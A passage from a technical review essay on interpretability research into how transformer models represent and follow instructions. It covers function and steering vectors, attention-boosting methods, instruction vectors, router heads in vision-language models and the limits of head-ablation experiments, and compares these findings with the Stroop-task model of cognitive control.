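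Adding examples to the prompt improved the vector at that colon in 12 of the 14 simple tasks. In the other two, the model had to count how many of three words were colours or fruits. With 32 examples, the models had become much better at counting, but the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token and one layer may not capture.

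The main pattern also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, where it held for function vectors too. Function vectors did not work in Gemma 3, for reasons that remain unclear. In Qwen3, the counting tasks transferred poorly, but so did translation into French and choosing the first of five words. Poor transfer is therefore not a reliable sign that a task is complex.

The two kinds of representation partly overlap. For simple tasks, a classifier trained on the other tokens worked perfectly at the colon before the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted the vector from the earlier colon, after "Q", at the colon before the answer, it partly restored performance on some tasks. Some usable information may therefore be present at the earlier colon, where it has no effect.

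They also tested how long an inserted vector keeps working. In one task, the model had to give the opposite of the first word and the maker of the second, a product, so "opponent, iDisk" became "ally, Apple". In tasks like this, the vector from the colon mainly supported the first answer, and vectors for later parts appeared at the commas between answers. Inserting one of these later vectors gave 20 to 46 percent accuracy on the next answer, depending on the model, and less than 2 percent on any answers after that. For some other tasks, such as certain list operations, a single vector supported the whole output.

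### Whether looking back counts as persistence

The Gemma and Qwen results look different from the sustained prefrontal activity in Miller and Cohen's theory. Information about the task can be detected in the models nearly all the time, but this is only a correlation, and the form shown to have an effect appears briefly before an answer. If persistence requires continuous activity that can direct processing at any moment, these models do not have it.

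A transformer may not need to hold a task this way, because its attention heads can look back at the instruction whenever an answer is due. Li and colleagues speculate that training discourages models from setting up a task before it is needed, because that would waste capacity.

The reply is convincing about the fading vectors. Li and colleagues removed the examples from the text before inserting a vector, so the model could not look back at them. When the examples remained, the models often completed the longer answers correctly. The fading shows that one vector does not maintain a task by itself, but it does not show that a model forgets its task during normal use.

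But looking back has to succeed every time. Suppose an attention head gives the instruction a match score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. With n other tokens, the instruction receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + n) of the attention weight, which is 94 percent when n is 10 and 13 percent when n is 1,000. With a match score of 10, the instruction would still receive 96 percent among 1,000 other tokens. Retrieval in long texts is therefore possible but requires a sharper match, which a model may or may not have learned. Sustained activity in the brain can also fail, but for different reasons, such as interference or damage.

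A failed retrieval may also be hard to correct. In Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks, the later layers mostly carried out the task encoded in the inserted vector, even though the prompt contained examples of another task. If the earlier layers form the wrong task vector at some position, the prompt may therefore do little to change the answer there, although the model can retrieve the task again at the next position.

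Repeated retrieval would count as persistence if it kept working late in a long task, but these studies do not establish that it does. Li and colleagues used examples instead of instructions, and their longest outputs were five words. A more direct test would be to extract the vector for "name the ink" before the first and fortieth answers in a Stroop list and compare how well each transfers the task to a new card. If the later vector were weaker, and strengthening it restored the right answer, the model would have a control signal that had failed to persist.

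## 2022 to 2026: steering and what an added vector does

Function vectors and the 1990 task units both work by addition, so a steering vector might bias a pathway as the task units do. It takes separate evidence to show whether a given vector does this and whether the model uses anything like it when nobody is steering.

### An added vector as a bias

A unit in an MLP layer multiplies the residual stream x by its weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the result through a curved function. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream, the unit's input becomes

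w · (x + v) + b = w · x + (b + w · v).

The extra term w · v is the same for every text, so the unit behaves as if it had a new bias. A task unit's +4 has the same effect on the units in its pathway. Because the activation function is curved, the shift can make a unit more or less sensitive to its other inputs.

However, a task unit connects to only one pathway and affects all of that pathway's units equally. A steering vector shifts, by different amounts, every unit in the layer whose weights are not at right angles to it, and some of those units may specifically promote "red" or "green". Adding a vector makes control by bias possible, but does not guarantee that the vector meets the bias criterion.

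In an attention head, the vector can change where information comes from. Suppose a researcher adds v only at the last position, where the head forms its query. The query changes from q to q + u, where u is v multiplied by the head's query matrix, and the score for position j becomes

(q · kⱼ + u · kⱼ) / √d.

The new term depends on the key, so positions whose keys align with u gain weight relative to the others. On a written Stroop card, suppose the word "GREEN" has a score of 2 and the ink label "red" has a score of 1, which gives "GREEN" 2.7 times as much weight. If the new term adds 2 for anything labelled as ink and 0 for anything labelled as a word, "GREEN" stays at 2 and "red" rises to 3, so "red" now has 2.7 times as much weight. The vector contains nothing specific to red, so it would favour any other ink equally.

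Adding v at every position also changes the keys and values. The change in the keys adds the same amount to every score, which cancels when the head converts scores into weights, as *DISCO* (2025) proves for vectors added directly to keys. In the many models that rotate queries and keys according to their position, the effect of a vector added to the residual stream cancels only roughly. The change in the values adds a constant to the head's output. Because so much changes at once, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) analyses adding a vector u to queries alone, which affects the scores only through the term u · kⱼ.

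This derivation leaves out normalisation. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so a unit receives roughly (w · x + w · v) / s, where s is the size of x + v. Because s depends on x, the added term varies somewhat with the text, and a large vector weakens everything else in the stream. When v is at right angles to x, the content loses about 11 percent of its strength if v is half as long as x, and about 68 percent if v is three times as long. The approximation also gets worse with depth, because later layers receive the nonlinear results of earlier ones.

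*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a steering vector that largely bypasses attention. The vector, trained to improve mathematical reasoning, acts near the end of a Qwen model, partly through an MLP layer and partly by changing the output probabilities directly. A vector that raises the probability of certain words is closer to supplying an answer than to biasing a pathway.

### Steering with and without a written instruction

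Researchers find steering vectors in several ways. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 method of searching for a vector that makes a chosen sentence more probable. Most later methods subtract one set of activations from another. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over many pairs.

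Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied the second approach to instructions. One prompt in a pair might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other for the same facts in JSON, a data format. They took the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the first prompt's from the second's, and averaged the differences over many requests. They then added this average direction at one layer and every token position.

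For format instructions, the size of the added vector depends on the prompt. The method adds just enough to bring the residual stream's component in the vector's direction up to the value usually measured when the instruction is present. If that value is 12 and a new prompt produces 5, the method adds 7, and if the prompt already produces 12, it adds nothing.

The experiments tested four fairly small models on output formats (such as lowercase, quotation marks or a particular language), length limits, and requests to include or avoid a word. Without a written format instruction, the models complied by accident about 10 percent of the time, for instance by using no commas. Steering raised this to about 30 percent. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied 60 to 90 percent of the time even without steering, and adding steering clearly helped two of the four. The vector therefore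 has some of the same effect as the written instruction, but the instruction's effect is much larger.

Stronger steering for brevity produced shorter text. Microsoft's Phi-3 model wrote a film plot in 324 words without steering, 81 words with a "be brief" vector at a strength of 20, and 23 words at a strength of 40. At a strength of 20, the vector also helped the model obey written limits of one to five sentences.

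A single steering direction works only if the instruction changes activations similarly across prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more successful when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed the same way as their average. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews evidence that some behaviours resist steering at every layer and strength, and that some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect.

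### Control or content

The word-avoidance test comes closest to the conflict in the Stroop task. One prompt was a request for the steps in documenting something in SAP, a business software system, with an instruction not to use the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps" anyway. Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors from instructions to avoid a word, but adding such a vector made the forbidden word more likely. Evidently the vector represented the word more strongly than the instruction to avoid it. They succeeded by subtracting a vector for including the word.

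The subtraction makes the model follow the instruction, but it does so by suppressing one particular word, so it fails the bias criterion. A vector averaged over requests to end with different sentences is probably too general to specify which sentence to use. Other vectors also carry some content. When Stolfo and colleagues converted them into words, the JSON vector promoted brackets and "json", and the German vector promoted "die" and "im".

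He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, broke instructions down further with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from many thousands. They wrote each instruction in six ways, including in Chinese, German and Japanese, and selected the features that were active most consistently when the instruction was present. For translation into French, adding the top feature alone never worked, even though it seemed relevant. With fifteen features, which worked best, the model showed some sign of attempting a French translation about 70 percent of the time and fully complied about 25 percent of the time. Adding more made the results worse.

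He and colleagues concluded that an instruction consists of several concepts, but their results also suggest a simpler explanation. Steering worked best at the last layer, was about half as effective one layer earlier, and failed before that. After the last layer, the model does almost nothing except compute word probabilities, so the features cannot change how it processes the current token. They can make French words more likely, and once the text contains some French, the model may continue in French by itself. This would explain why the outputs often looked like attempts at translation but were incorrect.

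In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on a model's activations from before it answered, to predict whether it would comply. On new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, the classifier ranked a prompt the model would obey above one it would not about 74 to 88 percent of the time. On new kinds of instruction, it was close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so it had not found a general signal of compliance.

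In an experiment with random directions as controls, steering along the classifier's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points. The direction was most closely related to the phrasing of the prompt, so it may reflect how easily the model turns a particular wording into a usable task signal.

### Boosting attention to the instruction

Attention steering changes the weights inside attention heads. Suppose the instruction receives a share s of a head's attention and a researcher multiplies its unnormalised weight by M. After the weights are rescaled to add up to one, its share is

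Ms / (Ms + 1 − s).

If the instruction starts with 5 percent and M is 5, its share becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95), or about 21 percent. Adding a constant B to the instruction's scores has the same effect as multiplying by M = exp(B), so a multiplier of 5 corresponds to adding about 1.6.

Three methods differ mainly in how they choose M and which heads they change:

- PASTA, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiplies the weight of everything outside the highlighted text by 0.01 in selected heads. This is equivalent to an M of 100, and it raises 5 percent to 84 percent.
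- SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, sets a target share for every head and intervenes only below it. With a target of 10 percent, it doubles the weight in the example, and the share rises to 9.5 percent.
- InstaBoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, uses one constant multiplier in every head and layer.

None of these methods directly selects the ink colour on a Stroop card. If a researcher boosts attention to the words "name the ink colour" in one attention head, "red" and "GREEN" both lose attention there, but the ratio between them stays the same. The rest of the model still has to turn the instruction into a preference for the ink. When boosting corrects an error, it suggests the model could do the task but was influenced too little by the instruction.

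PASTA had large effects on older models. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60 percent of the time without it and 97 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on changed facts, such as a statement that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. Training supports the old fact, much as it supports reading in the Stroop task. The model preferred the new fact 59 percent of the time without highlighting and nearly 100 percent with it. This is a weaker test of control, though, because the researchers had already chosen which information the model should follow.

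SpotLight improved instruction following in all seven models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. In conversations with five requests, accuracy fell by 18 percent from the first request to the last without SpotLight, and by 9 percent with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn prevented most of the decline. Both results support the idea that models fail to follow instructions partly because they retrieve them too weakly as the text grows.

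Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of successful answers, and the row for added vectors shows the best of five methods in each column.

| Method | Adopting a persona | Expressing an emotion | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 59.0 |
| Written instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 62.5 |
| Added vector | 58.5 | 52.7 | 59.0 |
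| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 56.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 58.0 |
| InstaBoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 62.5 |

Boosting helped most with emotions and did not improve question answering. Added vectors did worse than a plain written instruction in every column, and no single kind of vector was best in all of them.

Boosting attention to an instruction too much draws attention away from the content. With PASTA, GPT-J produced valid JSON 92 percent of the time, up from 29 percent, but it gave the right occupation in the right format only 19 percent of the time, down from 25. When Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama to sound sad and asked it to define art, its answer under a high SpotLight target expressed sadness but didn't define art. Added vectors fail differently. At high strength, one made the model repeat phrases about loss until the text no longer made sense.

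The methods also seem to differ in which heads they should steer. With PASTA, steering every head gave worse JSON results than no steering, so Zhang and colleagues searched for suitable heads, which takes about two hours according to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026). But Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results from steering all heads, and changing a single head or layer often did harm. The size of the boost probably explains the difference, since a multiplier of 100 in every head leaves little attention for anything else. These experiments therefore cannot show whether control normally depends on a few heads or many.

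### From a usable handle to a mechanism in use

A researcher can use a steering vector to change what a model does, but this does not show that the model uses the same direction when it follows a written instruction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering direction. Their argument is that, for small changes, adding a vector v to the residual stream changes the output scores by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the scores are to the residual stream. If another vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect.

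Their experiments add less. Adding small random vectors at right angles to a steering vector changed little, as one would expect in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also found that vectors from two different methods had similar effects even when they pointed in quite different directions, but the effects would also look similar if both vectors did very little.

Even random vectors can seem to work. In the comparison by Guardieiro and colleagues, random vectors raised success on the persona tasks from 16 to 26 percent and on toxicity tasks from 5 to 31 percent. Steering experiments therefore need a control that adds vectors of the same size in other directions.

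In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that let them tell whether a model used an edited activation. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each state included a bit, a 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one token without changing the written text. If the model used the representation, it would apply the next move to the altered state.

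It did so on 80 percent of items in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. Changing the next move changed the answer to match. The edit had supplied a state from which the model still had to compute the answer.

A function vector produced the altered next state 64 percent of the time in the first version, a result similar to that of Shih and colleagues' edit. The two interventions were different, though the answers alone might not have revealed it. No more than about 13 percent of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the residual stream that Shih and colleagues had edited.

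They also tested function vectors on two language tasks, the past tense in Qwen and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the typical difference that correct examples made at that layer. When scaled down to that typical size, they had almost no effect. In Llama, the task's own vector worked better than vectors of the same size in other directions, but in Qwen several other directions worked too.

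This is good evidence that a vector can steer successfully without recreating the model's usual state, but it covers only two settings, which were chosen because steering worked well in them. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, an activation the model had produced itself transferred the task. Shih and colleagues tried a similar replacement at one layer and got less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing that layer and all later ones. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues also changed behaviour with format vectors scaled to a natural level, although they applied them throughout the answer. Natural-sized signals can therefore work in some cases, and large vectors may work through a different mechanism.

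Removing a direction would give stronger evidence than adding one. Suppose researchers remove the candidate direction but leave the instruction to name the ink in the prompt. If the model then answers with the conflicting word, but still names the ink when the card has no word, following the instruction depended on that direction.

Finding the components that respond to the direction would also help. If disabling a few attention heads stops both the vector and the written instruction from working, without damaging the model's ability to read either label, the two probably share a mechanism. If only the vector stops working, it depended on components that the instruction does not need.

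## 2025 and 2026: instruction vectors and the heads that select a source

Some researchers have looked for the components a model uses to follow an instruction without steering. They have traced where the model represents the instruction. They have also given models two sources that disagree, told them which one to use, and searched for the attention heads that determine the answer. This second kind of experiment is closer to the Stroop task, because the model can fail by answering from the wrong source.

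### An instruction represented before the query

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-2, a family of open models available with and without instruction tuning. They used pairs of tasks with identical queries, so only the instruction determined which answer was correct. Given an adjective such as "big", the model had to state either its comparative ("bigger") or its antonym ("small"). Given an animal, it had to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. They also included four tasks from an existing benchmark, such as counting the objects in a sentence.

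Their patching experiment concerns the last token of the instruction, which is a full stop or a colon. For antonyms it goes like this:

1. Run the prompt "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by "big", and save the residual stream at the full stop.
2. Replace the whole instruction with one meaningless filler token and run the model on "big" again.
3. At one or two layers, overwrite the filler token's residual stream with the saved one.
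4. Measure how far "small" rises in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

The right answer rose, especially when the patch was at certain layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the saved activations instruction vectors. A token in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so the full stop carries no information about the adjective that follows it, and the vector cannot contain "small". This rules out the most obvious way of failing the bias criterion, except in the flying task, where the instruction lists "yes" and "no" and the vector could promote those two words.

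Li and colleagues found that a vector able to transfer a task usually appears only right before an answer. But in OLMo-2, some usable information about the task exists as soon as the instruction ends. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and Li and colleagues specified tasks with examples.

To test whether the vectors depend on wording, Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained linear classifiers to identify the task. The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate both before and after instruction tuning, so tuning evidently did not create the distinction between tasks. But a classifier could succeed just by detecting a trace of the word "antonym" or "opposite".

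Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from patching each one alone. On the flying task, for example, layers 3 and 7 worked much better as a pair. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the layers interact nonlinearly and that methods that test one component at a time will underestimate each layer's effect.

Their main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, exaggerates this effect because it hardly changes until the answer is near the top. Suppose either patch alone lifts "small" from rank 1,000 to rank 20, and both together lift it to rank 2. The separate gains are about 0.05 each, but the joint gain is about 0.50, even if the two patches contribute equally and independently to the answer's score. They report the same pattern in the raw scores, which do not have this problem.

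The significance tests are harder to defend. They include layers paired with themselves, such as layer 3 with layer 3, which is the same as patching one layer. A positive effect cannot be as large as twice itself, yet these pairs pass the test with the same extreme significance as the other pairs. Single layers are also among the ten most effective configurations for several tasks, so adding a second layer does not always help.

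Where pairs do work better, the reason may be that later tokens attend to the instruction's position at many different layers. After a patch at layer 3, the filler token has no instruction text to attend to, so it cannot gather whatever information the original full stop gathered between layers 3 and 7. A second patch at layer 7 supplies that information.

### Whether the vector selects a circuit

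Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors are "circuit selectors", where a circuit is a set of components that together perform some task. In their account, the early layers form the vector in much the same way for every instruction, and the vector then determines which later components process the query. If they are right, an instruction vector would do nearly the same job as a task demand unit.

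The evidence for this comes from tracing the model's computation without intervening on it. For each prompt, the researchers replaced every nonlinear step in the model with a linear one that gives the same result for that input. This splits the computation into a huge number of paths from input tokens to the output. To keep the number manageable, they followed each attention head only to the position it attended to most, and kept only the paths that would by themselves put the right answer among the top 100 tokens. They then recorded which heads lay on the paths starting at the end of the instruction.

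In the first two layers, the active heads were nearly the same for antonyms, comparatives and animal colours, but they differed in later layers. The flying task's instruction has two sentences, and the most productive starting point was the full stop after the first sentence, which already states a complete request.

These results fit the idea of a circuit selector, but also several other explanations. The traced paths are those that promote the right answer, and the paired tasks have different right answers. The heads that help produce "small" may differ from those that help produce "bigger" because the words differ, whatever the instruction vector does.

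The tracing is also unstable in the later layers, which are the ones that matter for the claim. The paper's overlap table compares the heads found on the same task when the tracing follows one position per head and when it follows two. The table reports the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers, but only 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. Following a third position changed the set of heads less. If a change of setting replaces most of the later heads on one task, a difference in later heads between two tasks is not strong evidence of separate circuits.

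Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran this analysis only on models with 1 billion parameters because of memory limits. A direct test of whether the antonym vector selects a circuit would put it into a prompt that asks for comparatives. The vector would be selecting a circuit if the model then answered with antonyms, and if disabling the heads on the antonym paths stopped it from doing so without affecting comparatives.

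### Images with false captions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested models that take pictures and text. They paired each photograph with a false caption, such as "A photo of a cat" for a picture of a dog, and asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said. The prompt offered five answers, including the dog and the cat.

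All four models did worse when the sources disagreed, and in most errors they named the object from the wrong source. The models differed in which source they favored. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked about the caption. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL could usually report either, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, it named the object in the image only about a third of the time.

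The models had the information they needed, since linear classifiers could recover both objects from the activations and, in the last layers, could tell almost perfectly whether image and caption agreed. Hua and colleagues therefore studied how the activations were organised, by clustering those in the last layer and measuring whether the clusters better matched the objects in the images or those in the captions. The better the clusters matched the requested source relative to the other, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and questions.

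That correlation could be this high even if the clustering resulted from the model's choice and played no part in making it. By the last layer, a model has largely determined its next word, so prompts that lead to the answer "dog" should have similar activations. If a model mostly answers from the caption, the clusters will mostly follow the captions.

### A router head and two promotion heads

Hua and colleagues then multiplied the last-token output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by a factor between −10 and 10, where 1 leaves the output unchanged. They recorded the model's answers to 200 questions about photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. Some heads, which the researchers call promotion heads, favoured one source regardless of the question. Others, which they call router heads, raised accuracy on both kinds of question as the factor increased.

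They tested head 14 in layer 11, a router head, on other datasets with its output multiplied by 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Image question, normal | Image question, head × 10 | Caption question, normal | Caption question, head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 95.2 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 40.6 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
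| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4 | 60.8 | 78.1 | 73.2 |

The head generalised fairly well. The small losses on CIFAR captions may just reflect accuracy that was already close to 100 percent. By contrast, applying the same amplification to the image promotion head raised accuracy on image questions by 4 to 13 points on every dataset but lowered it by 8 to 35 points on caption questions. Amplifying the caption promotion head had the opposite effect.

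CUB-Color is the exception and the dataset most like the Stroop task. Its photographs of birds have captions that name the wrong colour, so the model has to report either a colour it sees or a colour word it reads. Here the router head lowered accuracy on captions by 4.9 points. Hua and colleagues suggest that the model is poor at judging the birds' colours from the images. This could explain why image answers barely improved, but not why caption answers got worse.

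Results on the same dataset weaken the case that clustering drives the answer. When the question was about the caption, amplifying the router head made the clusters match the captions slightly better, but accuracy fell.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the router head only signals which source to use. The head could instead find the requested source by matching it to the question, then copy that source's label forward. Amplifying the head would improve both kinds of answer in either case. Copying the head's output between prompts that show different objects would distinguish these possibilities, as in the patching experiment with two Stroop cards.

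### Where the model makes the choice

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the instruction after the conflicting image and text, so its tokens could attend to both. They blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL and a similar model, InternVL3.

Blocking attention from the answer back to the image or text made little difference. Blocking attention from the instruction's tokens to the image or text shifted the model away from the requested answer much more. In the deeper layers, cutting the link from the instruction to the answer was also very damaging. The model seems to gather both candidate answers at the instruction, select one there, and pass the result on. Blocking a nearby request for a one-word answer had little effect, so position does not explain these results.

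Zhang and colleagues followed the choice through the layers by converting the activations at the instruction into scores for the two candidate answers. The higher-scoring candidate matched the model's answer no more often than chance in the early layers, but over 95 percent of the time in the deeper ones.

The information an instruction's tokens can carry therefore depends on where the instruction appears in the prompt. In the OLMo-2 experiments the instruction came first, so its tokens could carry only the task. When the instruction comes last, its tokens can also carry the answer, so an activation copied from them would be less likely to meet the bias criterion.

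On trials the models got wrong, attention still shifted the scores towards the requested source, but the competing answer still scored higher. The same thing happens in the 1990 network when the task input is too weak.

Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how far it shifted the balance towards the requested answer. They then set the outputs of the top 40 heads, about 5 percent of the total, to zero at the instruction's tokens. On prompts where Qwen2.5-VL had originally obeyed a request to use the text, obedience fell by around 60 percent. Doing the same to 40 random heads had little effect. They also amplified the top 30 heads on prompts where the model had used the wrong source, which corrected up to about 60 percent of the failures, though excessive amplification disrupted the model's language.

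Turning off 30 heads had little effect on general abilities. The score on IFEval, a benchmark of written instructions with checkable requirements such as avoiding commas, fell from 66.4 to 65.3. The score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.3 to 66.9, and the ability to answer questions about text in images did not decline.

### One controller or many selectors

Blocking these heads hardly affected IFEval scores, so the model does not seem to use them for following instructions in general. The heads for requests to use the image were mostly different from those for requests to use the text, and blocking only the few shared heads had almost no effect. The heads look like specific selectors with no general controller above them.

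But IFEval is a poor test of whether the two kinds of instruction share a mechanism. Avoiding commas does not require choosing between an image and a text, so a selector could be irrelevant to IFEval even if a more general mechanism controls that selector. Some of the blocked heads may also be promotion heads that carry the text's answer. Blocking them would then remove content but leave a controller earlier in the model intact. Zhang and colleagues selected heads for their direct effect on the candidate answers, which would probably miss any component that works only by influencing other heads.

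There is good evidence for a more general signal within one kind of choice, whether to answer from the prompt or from memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and told them either to ignore the context and answer "Paris" or to rely only on it and answer "London". The researchers looked for a single direction in the residual stream that encoded this choice.

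They trained a vector u of length 1 so that exchanging the activations' components along u between two prompts would exchange the answers. Having found it, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

Here h is the residual stream at the last token after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The first two terms remove the component of h along u, and the last term sets that component to c. With c = 6 the model should follow the statement, and with c = −6 it should answer from memory.

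A version of the model trained on this task gave both answers correctly for 83 percent of statements when steered this way, compared with 95 percent when given the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, where steering was more accurate than the written instruction, and in the base model when the prompt included examples. Models that separated the two instructions more widely along this direction were better at the task (correlation 0.908).

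This signal meets the bias criterion better than the router head does. The value 6 is the same for every question, so it cannot contain "London", and the model still has to find the answer. Patching at earlier layers supports this, since copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 switched the source, but the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24.

The correlation and the transfer to other versions suggest that the model normally uses this direction, although, as with any trained vector, it may not. The direction signals only the choice between the prompt and memory, so it might not help in a written Stroop task, where both answers are in the prompt. Minder and colleagues leave open whether it influences other kinds of instruction following.

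Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) compared six instructions from IFEval, such as writing only in English capitals or adding a title. They replaced the weights of one component in a base model with those from its instruction-tuned version. They then measured how much closer the model's activations came to a direction associated with the instruction, found using Stolfo and colleagues' steering method.

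For all six instructions, individual MLP units in the early layers seemed to supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collected it and passed it on, and later MLP units turned it into output. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance on the capitals task, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little, so they apparently pass the signal on rather than create it.

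The individual heads and units overlapped only modestly between instructions. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 most important early units for one instruction, performance usually recovered most on that instruction and to some extent on others. They had chosen these six instructions because steering worked well on them; the steering directions for the other IFEval instructions were too weak to study. Their measure also depends on the assumption that the steering direction reflects how the model normally follows the instruction.

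The combined evidence favours many partly overlapping selectors over one controller for all instructions. This doesn't count against the learning claim's opponents, because the 1990 network also had no general controller, only a unit for each task. A transformer that learned a separate selector for each kind of choice would have counterparts to those units. But it might not be able to produce a selector for an instruction unlike any in its training data, as Miller and Cohen's "bumblydoodle" example requires.

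### What instruction tuning changes

Minder and colleagues found that the same direction worked before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that tuning uses components the base model already has. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined this in three pairs of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether tuning brings new attention heads into use or only changes the influence of existing ones when the prompt contradicts the model's memory.

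The model had to complete prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the false answer in the prompt and the true answer it remembered. They called heads that favoured the prompt's answer "context heads" and heads that favoured the remembered answer "memory heads".

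The important heads were mostly the same before and after tuning, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82. Two lists of ten heads that share eight would score 0.67. Most of the important heads were in the upper half of the network in both versions. Only two or three heads in each pair of models switched from favouring one source to favouring the other. The connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61.

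They then disabled the five strongest context heads. The table shows how often each model gave the prompt's false answer and how much that rate changed.

| Model | Base: false answers | Base: change | Tuned: false answers | Tuned: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | −31 points | 26.3% | −10 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | −41 points | 22.0% | −12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | −83 points | 36.9% | −34 points |

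The drop is smaller in the tuned models mainly because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. Disabling the heads removed a similar share of the false answers in the base and tuned versions of each model: about 95 and 92 percent in Gemma, 64 and 55 percent in Qwen, and 46 and 38 percent in Llama. This supports the conclusion that tuning kept the heads and changed how much influence they had.

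"Gating" is a less certain description of the connections. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to judge gating by the overlap between heads, even if the connections changed. Qwen's heads only just reach the threshold of 0.6, and its connections overlap by 0.39. Only Llama met the stricter standard of preserving both heads and connections. Another limitation is that most of the prompts were about athletes and their sports.

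The prompts contained no instruction about which source to use, so the study measured the models' default preference and how tuning shifted it. Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false statement, but when a longer passage supported the same falsehood with invented details, the tuned models still accepted it 88 to 99 percent of the time. In Stroop terms, the study shows that tuning can change which response is prepotent, but not how an instruction overrides that response.

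### What head ablation can establish

Most of the claims about selectors depend on experiments that switch attention heads off or amplify them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, to show how easily such experiments go wrong.

Removing a single attention head requires intervening at the right point. Each attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. Setting a head's section to zero before the mixing removes that head, but doing so afterwards removes a bit of every head. Huang found an existing program that set the section to zero after the mixing. On a task of copying repeated words, its results for individual heads were almost unrelated to the correct ones (a correlation of 0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

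Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 got 99.5 percent of the copying task right, so disabling a head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. It got no arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy there could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples, and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the answer's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

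Those five heads clearly affect copying, but Huang could not establish that they are specific to it. They affected copying more than arithmetic, and this gap was somewhat larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), but the difference was weaker in a larger repetition of the experiment (p = 0.274). The evidence for specificity was strong in a smaller relative of GPT-2.

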